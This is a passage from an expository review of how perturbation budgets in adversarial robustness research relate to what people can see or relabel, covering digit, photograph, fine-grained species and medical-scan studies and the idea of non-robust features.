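The MNIST budget is 19 times the ImageNet one, but nobody claims that this ratio reflects how well people see changes in the two kinds of image. The MNIST budget goes back to the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues chose for these images, whose pixels are mostly either ink or blank paper. In 2017 Madry and colleagues trained an influential MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3, and that figure became a standard test. Like 0.25, it can only support the claim that a change preserves the digit's correct label, not that people can't see the change.

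Researchers have largely taken their budgets for photographs from earlier papers. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) took their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, from two earlier papers. For Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they took 0.005, little more than one brightness step, from another paper. Their MNIST budget was 0.1, a third of the usual one.

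### Digits that change inside the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, wrote the label-change distance of an image x as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} },

where O is the label that people give, y is the original label and ⊥ means that no label fits. A digit that dissolves into an unreadable smudge therefore doesn't count. It has to become a different digit.

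The team looked for such changes within the budgets that MNIST defences were claimed to withstand. Their program slightly shifted and rotated training digits of other classes to line them up with each test digit, then used the closest match as a guide for altering the test digit. For the 0-norm, it also divided the difference between the two digits into clusters of pixels and tried applying only some of them. In one example, this turned an 8 into a 3. One team member altered another 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

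Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the raters agreed on the same new label:

| Alteration | Digits that changed label |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| 0-norm, about 26 of 784 pixels | 55% |
| infinity-norm of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| infinity-norm of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| infinity-norm of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| infinity-norm of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

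So at least a fifth of the digits have a label-change distance of 0.3 or less. The true share may be higher, because the program missed many possible changes at 0.4 and may also have missed some at 0.3.

Suppose ink has the value 1 and paper 0. With a budget of 0.4 per pixel, someone can draw a new stroke at 0.4 and fade an old one to 0.6. With a budget of 0.5, every pixel could become the same grey, leaving no digit. Goodfellow and colleagues found that people could still read digits altered by 0.25 to mislead a network, but hand edits within a similar budget could mislead people too.

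One defence from 2019 came with a proof that it labelled at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's new labels only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's new labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that every image within the budget keeps the original digit's label.

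An undefended network matched the new label on 33% of the digits that people had relabelled at 0.3, while the network trained against changes of up to 0.3 matched it on none. Training a network to ignore all changes within a budget also teaches it to ignore those that turn one digit into another. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported this weakness in MNIST networks.

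Would a better distance formula help? Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another. They prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest example. (A budget that merely avoids label changes needs less, because it may exclude many harmless changes.)

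Photographs have the same problem when the object is small. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple makes a change with a 2-norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm, spread over the whole picture, is imperceptible.

### Photographs that people relabel at 8/255

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, most of them as different as ships, frogs and trucks, so one might expect people to still label the photographs correctly after a change of 8 steps. Sharif and colleagues showed that people mislabel them at about 25 steps, but did not test the customary budget of 8.

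In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that labelled 73.71% of 10,000 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a budget of 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that the network had mislabelled. A picture counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

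The remaining 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the test set, counted as invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the altered picture seemed to show an object of another class. The others showed no clear object.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked pictures correctly. This assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network did, and it implies about 64% accuracy on the pictures that fooled it. But the attack didn't cause every error. The paper reports that people did 25% worse on the altered versions than on the originals, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the 727 pictures were probably hard to read from the start, and three raters from the research team are a small sample.

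The choice of network also matters. This one was trained to resist small perturbations, so the attack often had to change what the picture seemed to show. At the same budget, an attack on an ordinary network would probably change people's labels far less often.

Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so about six percentage points of its apparent shortfall came from pictures whose original label the raters could no longer reliably recognise.

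### Why real images can still lie far apart

Yang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They measured the infinity-norm distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, and report the smallest such distance in each dataset:

| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
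| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

All of these distances are more than twice the budget. (Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates, some of which had two different labels.)

They also prove that, for classes separated like this, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Suppose the closest images from different classes are 2r apart, and the classifier chooses whichever class contains the nearest image. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

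This doesn't contradict the experiments with altered images, because Yang and colleagues measured the distance between real images with different labels, while Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an image must be altered before people label it differently. That second distance can't be larger than the distance to the nearest real image that people label differently, but it can be much smaller, just as a town 5 kilometres from a border can be 200 kilometres from the nearest town on the other side. Most images that people could label don't appear in any dataset. MNIST, for example, contains only centred, straightened digits, so it has few of the odd in-between shapes that a person with an image editor can draw.

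The classifier in the proof would still give the digits altered by hand at 0.3 their old labels. A standard robustness test would mark those labels correct, even though people now see different digits.

The closest pair of training digits from different classes is 0.737 apart, so the image halfway between them is within 0.37 of both. At a perturbation limit of 0.4, a robust classifier would have to give that image both labels, which is impossible.

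The infinity-norm is also a poor guide to whether two classes look alike, because it depends only on the value that differs most. Two separate photographs almost never line up pixel for pixel, so the distance is large whatever they show. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and even farther from the other images in its own. The separation between classes does not fully determine how robust a network will be, either. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that larger distances generally went with higher robust accuracy, but versions of MNIST with equal distances gave different results.

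### Large changes that leave the answer intact

A network can also keep giving the original label after people can no longer recognize the object. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual conditions by requiring the perturbation to be larger than a set size and the network to keep the original label. The attack adjusts the picture to keep the network confident in that label, and moves the picture further from the original whenever it gets too close.

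The main results use other networks as stand-ins for people, but Borji also collected 260 judgments from five participants. They looked at CIFAR-10 pictures and could answer "cannot tell". The attacked network labelled all of these pictures correctly:

| 2-norm of the change | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 85% | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
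| "Cannot tell" | 7% | 6% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |

Each column after the first has only 12 to 23 judgments, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall drop is too large to be due to chance. The pilot was too small to show whether these perturbations affect people differently from random noise of the same size.

People did as well at a distance of 2.5 as on the unaltered pictures. A change within 8/255 has a 2-norm of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, but Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of pictures that people could no longer label correctly after such changes. The distance at which people can no longer give the original label therefore depends on the direction of the change, even for classes this different. At 16, most participants chose "cannot tell" instead of naming another class, so these pictures had lost their original label without gaining a new one.

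Adversarial training didn't prevent this failure. A network trained this way withstood ordinary attacks on 45% of pictures, but its output still stayed the same for all the heavily altered ones.

### When a small mark decides the label

When the labels are for unlike objects, a person who sees no difference between two pictures can usually assume that they have the same label. This assumption is much less safe for similar species, because the label may depend on a mark that most people have never learned to look for. For example, the small moth *Idaea biselata* has a distinctive dot in the middle of each wing, but someone who doesn't know this may see the dot and ignore it.

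Even careful labellers make more mistakes with living things than with objects. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) re-scored the best human labeller from a 2020 study by Shankar and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, accepting any label that fitted the picture. This person was right on 99.0% of the objects and 95.4% of the organisms, so the error rate was more than four times as high for organisms. Most people would presumably do worse. By 2022, two networks had overtaken this labeller on all classes combined, but not on objects alone.

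Labels are also less reliable for species. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, worked with experienced birdwatchers and experts to label 48,562 photographs in 555 categories of North American birds. *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018) quotes their finding that paid online workers had "alarmingly poor performance" on such classes, which left error rates of over 4% in the similar-looking categories of popular datasets, including ImageNet. Van Horn and colleagues conclude that training can tolerate some wrong labels, but measuring accuracy requires a test set checked by experts.

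*Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports a higher error rate, 12.3%, for ImageNet's wildlife pictures and gives inexperienced annotators as the likely main cause. Many pictures labelled as the rare black-footed ferret appear to show domestic ferrets. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels from five raters and, for animals, added the original label as a sixth vote because the original labels partly drew on expert websites.

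These errors affect robustness tests directly. If a photograph is mislabeled before anyone alters it, copying its label to every image within ε mislabels those images too.

Popular robustness tests mostly don't require models to tell similar species apart. CIFAR-10 has a single class for all birds. Restricted ImageNet has nine broad classes, one of which combines all the dog breeds, so the distances that Yang and colleagues measured there don't include the distance between one breed and another. Measuring that distance might not reveal the problem, because photographs of two similar moths would differ a great deal in pose and background even if a small edit to either moth could change its apparent species.

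### One wing bar, three answers

Suppose two species of small brown bird differ only in a pale bar across the wing. In a photograph of the barred species, the bar is 20 brightness steps lighter than the feathers around it. An attacker with a budget of ε can darken the bar by ε and lighten the nearby feathers by ε, which reduces the contrast by 2ε. In this invented example, three ways of deciding the label give different results:

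| ε | Contrast of the bar | Novice | Expert | Bird that was photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | some brown bird | barred species | barred species |
| 2 | 16 | some brown bird | barred species | barred species |
| 5 | 10 | some brown bird | unsure | barred species |
| 8 | 4 | some brown bird | plain species | barred species |

The novice might not notice the change until ε reached 15, and so would call the last photograph the same as the first, while the expert would name a different species. The dataset's label is the species of the bird that was photographed, so editing the file doesn't change it.

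If a network answers "plain species" at ε = 8, a test that copies the original label counts this as an error, even though the expert gives the same answer. If the label is meant to describe what the altered picture shows, the network is right and the picture isn't an adversarial example. Borji proposed in 2022 that the true label should come from experts or physical measurement, but in this case the expert and the measurement disagree.

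The example also reverses the usual order of the thresholds. For a single viewer, the label-change distance should rarely be smaller than the JND, because people seldom rename a bird without noticing a change in it. Here, though, the expert's label changes somewhere between 5 and 8 steps, while the novice's JND is 15. A budget based on what ordinary viewers notice would therefore allow changes that lead an expert to name a different species.

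Even if every viewer were an expert, a smaller budget would still be needed. An attacker can also paint a bar with a contrast of 2ε onto the plain species. At ε = 5, photographs of both species can have a contrast of 10, and a classifier that relies on the bar can't label both correctly. The budget would then be the reason it fails at 8/255, and a better network could avoid the failure only if the birds differed in some other way. For this pair, ε has to stay below 5. Another pair might need a different limit, which is one reason to let the budget vary by input.

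A change confined to the bar and the feathers beside it has a small 2-norm, so checking the 2-norm would not catch it. If that area covers 240 pixels, changing all three colours by 8 steps gives a 2-norm of 8 × √720, or about 215. The same 8-step limit allows a 2-norm of about 3,104 over a whole photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

### Teaching novices which differences count

If novices can learn to use marks like the wing bar, the novice and expert columns describe stages of training rather than fixed kinds of observer. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) trained people online to sort four species of *Idaea* moth, four types of skin lesion, or two types of colon tissue. In most of the experiments, the categories had made-up Greek names so that participants couldn't guess from prior knowledge.

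Participants labelled 128 training pictures and learned the right answer after each one. They then labelled 40 new, unaltered pictures without feedback. A control group trained on randomly chosen, unaltered pictures. The L-WISE group received two kinds of help during the first six of eight training blocks:

- An adversarially trained network altered each picture to look more typical of its own class. The changes had a 2-norm of at most 8 in the first block, and this limit halved with each block.
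- The network's score for the correct class served as a measure of difficulty. Training began with the easiest tenth of the pictures and gradually admitted harder ones.

The alteration works like an adversarial attack in reverse. It looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

L_y(x + δ) − average of L_c(x + δ) over the other classes c,

subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, where L_c is the network's score for class c before it converts the scores into probabilities, and y is the correct class. Talbot and colleagues describe the result for the moths as subtle, though the wing dots of *Idaea biselata* visibly grow. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a picture has 224 × 224 pixels, a 2-norm of 8 corresponds to a typical change of about 5 brightness steps per value.

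The researchers also tested each kind of help separately, and with the order of the training pictures shuffled. These are the accuracies on the unaltered test pictures, where guessing would give 25%:

| Training | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 38% |
| Altered pictures, alteration fading | 58% | 45% |
| Altered pictures, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easier pictures first | 49% | 44% |
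| Easier pictures, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Both kinds of help (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

L-WISE raised the margin of accuracy above chance by 33% for colon tissue. The paper's headline gains of 33% to 72% are all increases in this margin, so the 72% gain for skin lesions corresponds to about nine percentage points of accuracy.

Even ordinary training changed which differences people could use, since the control group ended well above chance on moths that the researchers had not named for them beforehand. The altered pictures added to this effect, and people applied what they had learned to unaltered pictures. Talbot and colleagues suggest that the alterations drew attention to relevant marks or weakened distracting ones.

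But unaltered easy pictures in shuffled order raised accuracy by about as much, so the gain didn't require altered pictures. The combined method wasn't significantly more accurate than the best single kind of help. Its clearer advantage was that training took 20% to 23% less time than for the control group.

The same study compared different changes to pictures of familiar animals, which people saw for 17 milliseconds. The network's changes, with a 2-norm of up to 20, raised accuracy from 75% to 84%. Three ordinary ways of improving lighting and contrast changed the pictures more, with average 2-norms of 26, 43 and 106, but had no significant effect on accuracy.

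Such training could lead learners to rely too much on smoothness when judging moles. With large budgets, the network made harmless moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs. This exaggerates a real difference from melanoma, which tends to have irregular borders, but it hides how varied harmless moles are.

The experiment measured whether people could name the species, not whether they could see the marks. A novice who fails to use the moth's dot may not have detected it, or may have seen it without knowing that it matters. Training could lower the JND in the first case, but in the second the novice needs only to learn what the dot means. To separate these effects, researchers would have to measure each participant's JND for the dot before and after training, along with the size of change at which the participant names another species.

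## Medical scans and expert readers

The novices in Talbot and colleagues' study learned from 128 pictures, while radiologists train for years. Radiologists notice signs that most people overlook, such as a few white specks in a mammogram (a breast X-ray). An average viewer's threshold is therefore a poor guide to what a radiologist will notice in a scan.

Unlike most photographs, most scans are grey, and soft tissue often forms large, even areas with little texture to hide a perturbation. Disease may show up only as a slight difference in brightness between neighbouring tissues. A change just large enough to see may therefore be large enough to imitate or erase a sign of disease, so the just noticeable difference can be close to the label-change distance.

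Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, report that attacks developed on ordinary photographs tend to stand out on grey scans. Their own attack changes only patches of background outside the diseased region, by up to 16/255. They describe it as imperceptible, but three medical interns gave its images an average quality score of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 meant the changes were noticeable but the scan was still interpretable. An earlier attack scored 1.5. Avoiding the diseased region helps to preserve the diagnosis, but it doesn't hide the noise, because the background of a scan is often plain black.

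### One scan, several displays

A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units. Water is 0, air is −1,000, and dense bone can exceed 1,000. A screen with 256 grey levels can't show this whole range in detail, so the radiologist picks a narrower range, called a window, and the software spreads it over the available greys. Everything below the window appears black and everything above it white.

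Typical windows are about 1,500 units wide for the lungs and 80 units wide for the brain. Suppose that a perturbation changes some values inside the window by 5 units. The change on the screen is 5 × 256/1,500, or 0.85 grey levels, in the wide window, and 5 × 256/80, or 16 levels, in the narrow one:

| | Window of 1,500 units | Window of 80 units |
|---|---|---|
| Grey levels per Hounsfield unit | 0.17 | 3.2 |
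| A change of 5 units on the screen | 0.85 levels | 16 levels |
| A budget of 8/255 in Hounsfield units | 47 | 2.5 |

The same perturbation is practically invisible on the lung setting and can be plain on the brain setting, where it is four times the level at which the median participant noticed noise on the panda. (Scanner noise is often a few units in a head scan, so it would partly hide a fine speckle. But an even patch 5 units darker than its surroundings might look like an early stroke, which darkens brain tissue by only a few units.)

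The window also hides some changes completely. Healthy lung tissue, at around −850, is black in a brain window that runs from 0 to 80, and it would still be black if an attacker raised its value by 100 units.

The last row of the table shows that a budget in brightness steps means little for a CT scan unless the window is stated too. Radiologists also switch windows as they read, so an attacker who alters the scan file has to keep the change invisible in every window the radiologist might use. But if the attacker alters only a picture exported for the network, and the radiologist opens the original file, the radiologist never sees the perturbation.

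### The same budget on three kinds of image

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, applied the same budgets to chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and microscope images of lymph node tissue. They scaled pixel values from −1 to 1 and tried infinity-norm budgets from 0.01 to 0.06. On this scale, 0.02 is about 2.5 of the usual 255 brightness steps.

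They measured the networks' performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attacks came from substitute networks, since a real attacker would probably not have access to the hospital's own. With the fast gradient sign method and a budget of 0.02, the results were:

| Images | How visible the change was | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked | AUC, shuffled noise |
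|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | visible, though quite subtle | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Retina photographs | almost imperceptible | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Tissue images | almost imperceptible | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

For the last column, Bortsova and colleagues moved the attack's pixel changes to random positions. This kept every p-norm the same but made the noise almost harmless to the networks.

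The paper's first authors judged visibility by comparing some of the altered images with the originals side by side. They knew which images they had altered, and they looked at X-rays reduced to 256 × 256 pixels, far fewer than a radiologist would normally see. They also computed SSIM for all the images, and it too differed between the three kinds of image.

Bortsova and colleagues suggest that colour, evenness, contrast and resolution explain the differences. They recommend choosing the budget for each kind of image and considering whether a person is likely to inspect it. They note that nobody has established an SSIM value below which a change becomes visible, and that no formula fully captures what people see. They think the best test would be a blinded study with medical experts, which they did not carry out.

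*VSF-Med* (2025), a framework for testing medical models that take both images and text, relies on an SSIM threshold of 0.85 "to ensure human imperceptibility" instead of such a study. As printed, the rule requires a score of at most 0.85, which would reject the copies closest to the original. Presumably the rule should be "at least 0.85", but that wouldn't guarantee invisibility either. One of the framework's alterations adds arrows to the scan, and because SSIM averages over the whole picture, a small but obvious arrow could leave the score well above 0.85.

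### Were medical networks easier to fool?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, concluded that medical networks were easier to attack than networks for ordinary photographs. They had full access to networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, a collapsed lung or skin cancer. Without an attack, the networks classified 88% to 94% of images correctly. Projected gradient descent with a budget of 1/255 reduced accuracy to less than 0.5% on all three tasks.

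For chest X-rays, a perturbation budget of 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 0.56%. A change that small is certainly invisible, but an ordinary 8-bit file can't store it. The attack works only if the altered values reach the network directly or the file format records finer steps, as some medical formats do.

The comparison with photographs is weaker than these figures suggest. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on photographs often needed more than 8/255, but those attacks had to produce one particular wrong label. The attacks by Ma and colleagues could produce any wrong label, which is easier. The original panda attack could also produce any wrong label, and it needed only about one brightness step (1/255).

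Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness. Biological textures may draw a network's attention to large areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, although they concede that some photographs have complex textures too. They give more weight to the size of the networks. A network designed to sort photographs into a thousand classes is larger than it needs to be to tell "healthy" from "diseased", and Ma and colleagues found that its error rose very steeply when they changed a medical image slightly.

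By contrast, Bortsova and colleagues found that when attackers lacked access to the network, the perturbations became visible before they were highly effective. They also warn that perturbations with the same budget may be both more effective and more visible on one kind of image than on another, so comparing budgets alone doesn't show which system is easier to attack unnoticed.

Later evidence also suggests that tiny changes can fool a network when the attacker has the right access. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that perturbations limited to 0.004, about one brightness step, cut accuracy to 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI. The review also describes medical networks as less stable than those for photographs, but these three figures don't establish that, because undefended networks for photographs can also fail at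 one step.

Ma and colleagues also found that a simple program could recognise their altered scans from the attacked network's internal features, with an AUC above 98%. On photographs, similar detectors often scored below 80% against some attacks. A perturbation that no radiologist can see may therefore still be easy to detect with software. But these attacks were not designed to avoid detection, and Bortsova and colleagues note that attackers who know about a defence can often get around it. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) still describes detection as a very hard problem with no satisfactory general solution.

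### Radiologists looking for altered mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether breast radiologists could pick out altered mammograms. The researchers trained generative networks to add cancerous-looking tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones, rather than adding noise within a p-norm budget. The edits flipped a diagnosis network's answer on 69.1% of the images it had classified correctly.

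Four radiologists and one radiologist in specialist training took part. They first looked at 100 mammograms that they knew to be real, then judged another 100, all real, without being told so. In the main test they judged 436 images, about half of them edited, as "real", "not real" or "unsure". For training, they then studied 100 examples that showed a real image, its edited version and the difference between the two. Finally, they judged 440 new images. These are their results before and after the training:

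| Reader (years of experience) | Edited images spotted | Real images recognised as real | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the four more experienced readers recognise edited images, with little or no loss of accuracy on real ones. The table supports this only for Reader 3. Reader 2 spotted 14 percentage points more of the edited images but also called 16 points more of the real ones fake. Because this reader never answered "unsure", sensitivity (d′) is easy to calculate, and it was 0.41 before training and 0.36 after. Reader 2 had become more likely to call an image fake but no better at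 telling fakes from real mammograms. Readers 1 and 4 spotted almost exactly as many edited images as before.

Experience didn't predict success either. Reader 4, with seven years of experience, did best in both tests, ahead of three colleagues with 12 to 14 years.

Readers 1 and 2 also judged a lower-resolution version of the test. Before training, Reader 1 spotted 61% of the edited images in this version, compared with 29% at the higher resolution. Reader 2 spotted fewer edited images, 31% compared with 51%, but recognised more of the real ones, 92% compared with 65%. Once false alarms are included, both readers were better at telling edited images from real ones at the lower resolution. Even the higher-resolution images had fewer pixels than the original mammograms, so the test doesn't show what radiologists would notice at full resolution.

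The edits in this study, like those to the bird's wing bar, were meant to change what the image showed, and the readers made no diagnoses. The study therefore tested whether experts recognise an image as altered, not whether an alteration can escape notice and leave the diagnosis unchanged.

More recent studies have asked radiologists to spot entirely artificial scans. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 320 real X-rays and 1,280 artificial ones made by general-purpose image generators. The radiologists saw one image at a time and didn't know how many were artificial. They spotted 45.0% of the artificial X-rays and mistook 7.6% of the real ones for artificial, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. They spotted 56.1% of the X-rays generated from a text description alone, but 34.0%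 of those generated from a text description and a real X-ray of a healthy person.

Wang and colleagues show that experts often fail to recognise an artificial scan when they see it alone, but a generated X-ray is not made by adding a small perturbation to an original. Bortsova and colleagues asked for a study in which experts look for faint noise without knowing which scans contain it, and neither Wang and colleagues' study nor the mammogram study does this.

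### When experts disagree about the original

A perturbation can preserve an image's correct label only if the image has one. Almost everyone agrees on whether a photo shows a panda, but radiologists may disagree about a faint shadow on an unaltered X-ray. Researchers then need a panel of experts, a biopsy, or a record of what later happened to the patient to determine the label.

A biopsy shows what disease the patient had, and editing the scan doesn't change that. A panel of expert readers can judge what the altered scan appears to show. If an attacker erases the only visible sign of a tumour, the panel may reasonably call the scan healthy even though the biopsy found cancer.

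Zhou and colleagues relied on biopsies for the 366 women with cancer and on at least a year of follow-up for the 918 without. Biopsy results are not available for everyone. In *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, the researchers deliberately took about half of their 740 test examinations from patients who had had a biopsy, but 1,022 of the 1,440 breasts in the final analysis still had no biopsy result. Of the rest, biopsies had found 62 to be malignant and 356 benign.

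Balli and colleagues avoided the problem by scanning a plastic test body whose contents were known. Fast gradient perturbations that they describe as visually imperceptible made their network misclassify up to 75% of the images. Attacks on finding the object's position succeeded less often, about 25% of the time for small perturbations and 42% for moderate ones. But a plastic body can't provide labels for the variety of diseases in real patients.

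A panel vote can be unreliable because experts can agree with each other and still be wrong. In a 2025 study, *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, four expert readers judged whether bone scans were real or artificial. They disagreed on 239 of 400 scans, or 60%. If they had guessed by tossing coins, they would have disagreed on about 87.5%. The readers therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but their average accuracy was slightly below 50%.

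Disagreement also complicates the evidence that an attack leaves a diagnosis unchanged. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw X-rays. They kept the generator and the diagnosis network fixed and adjusted the encoding of a short text prompt until the redrawn X-ray misled the network. One network's AUC for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell from 0.79 to 0.39.

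A clinician then compared the diagnoses. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the X-rays in the atelectasis test and for 73.8% in a test with 15 possible diseases. The first figure suggests that the network failed on many images that still supported the same diagnosis. The perturbation could still have changed other information in those images, such as the features that let networks predict a patient's race from an X-ray.

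The second figure is harder to interpret, because clinicians don't always repeat their own readings. Suppose someone reads the same unaltered X-ray twice, with a 2% chance of changing each of 15 independent yes-or-no answers. The chance that all 15 stay the same is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, almost exactly the reported share. Without second readings of the originals, we can't tell how many of the changed diagnoses were due to the attack. Pal and colleagues call for several radiologists and a formal analysis of how well they agree.

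Such a study should also prevent readers from remembering the original when they see the altered version. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* provides a possible design. Ten radiologists read the same 720 breast examinations, but each radiologist saw a given examination blurred to a different degree. Researchers could replace the blur with adversarial noise and compare the diagnoses at each strength without showing anyone the same scan twice. But the radiologists in that study chose their own equipment, and a study of visibility would at least have to record the display settings.

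### When nobody looks at the scan

Some networks process scans that no person inspects first, or ever. Does it matter, then, whether anyone could see the perturbation?

Whether a perturbation counts as imperceptible depends on who the attacker is trying to deceive. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) argued that medicine might be uniquely exposed to adversarial attacks because fraud can be profitable and the technical systems are vulnerable. Their attacks succeeded in three clinical areas, both with and without access to the network. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a clinic could alter scans to get paid for unnecessary treatment, or that a company could make a drug look more effective in a trial. They cite an estimate that fraud and error consume about 6% of global health care spending. These arguments concern motive and don't show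 that anyone has carried out such attacks.

*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026) finds that attackers still have opportunities to interfere at almost every stage between the tissue slide and the network's result. They could alter the image file in storage or in transit, or tamper with the glass covering the tissue before imaging.

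A clinic that alters its own scans doesn't have to hide the changes from its staff. If an insurer's software approves claims without human review, visible noise would serve the clinic just as well as invisible noise. Invisible noise is more useful if the insurer later audits the claim and someone opens the stored image.

The objection fails when a clinician reads the same image, but invisible noise may not help the attacker much there either. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the noise leaves a tumour visible and the network reports a healthy breast, the radiologist can notice the contradiction without noticing the noise. This protects the patient only if the radiologist forms an independent judgment in time. Pal and colleagues warn that a wrong result can also change the order in which radiologists read scans or draw their attention away from a finding. If the network moves a scan to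 the back of the queue, the patient may wait longer for the right diagnosis.

In MRI, the image a doctor sees may not be the one the attacker changed. Software turns the scanner's measurements into a picture, and doctors normally look only at the picture. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* reports perturbations that are invisible in the software's input but often distort the reconstructed picture significantly. Whether a doctor would notice the attack depends less on whether the change to the input is visible than on whether the distorted picture still looks like plausible anatomy. The paper adds that ordinary noise might produce similar perturbations, in which case a patient could get a misleading scan without any attack.

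## Features that networks use and people do not

A perturbation that nobody can see in a scanner's data may become large once software turns the data into a picture. Similarly, a change that people can't see in a picture can become large inside a classifier. A perceptual metric limits how different two pictures look to people, but not how much the network's evidence for a label changes.

Suppose photographs of dogs and cats differ by a faint speckle. In dog pictures, a fixed half of the 10,000 pixels are on average 1 brightness step too bright, and the other half are 1 step too dark. In cat pictures, the pattern is reversed. Each pixel also varies independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 20 steps, so nobody sees the speckle. But a network can flip the sign of the second half and then average all 10,000 pixels. The result is about +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with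 a standard deviation of only 20/√10,000 = 0.2, so the network almost never confuses the two.

An attacker who moves every pixel 2 steps against the speckle changes the average from +1 to −1. The picture looks almost the same to a person, but the network's evidence has reversed. Brightening the whole picture by 8 steps may be visible, but it does not change the average.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that real datasets contain many patterns that people do not use, and that networks learn them because they help predict the correct label.

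### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions apply to a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data.

- A feature is **useful** if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0, where E is the average over the data. It then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
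- It is **robustly useful** if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0, where the minimum runs over all perturbations δ that the attacker may use. The feature still predicts the label after the worst allowed change.
- It is **useful but non-robust** if it meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above 0, but fails the second even for γ = 0.

For the speckle, the first average is about 0.98, and the second is about −0.98 with a budget of 2 steps. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, while adversarial training penalises it for using non-robust ones.

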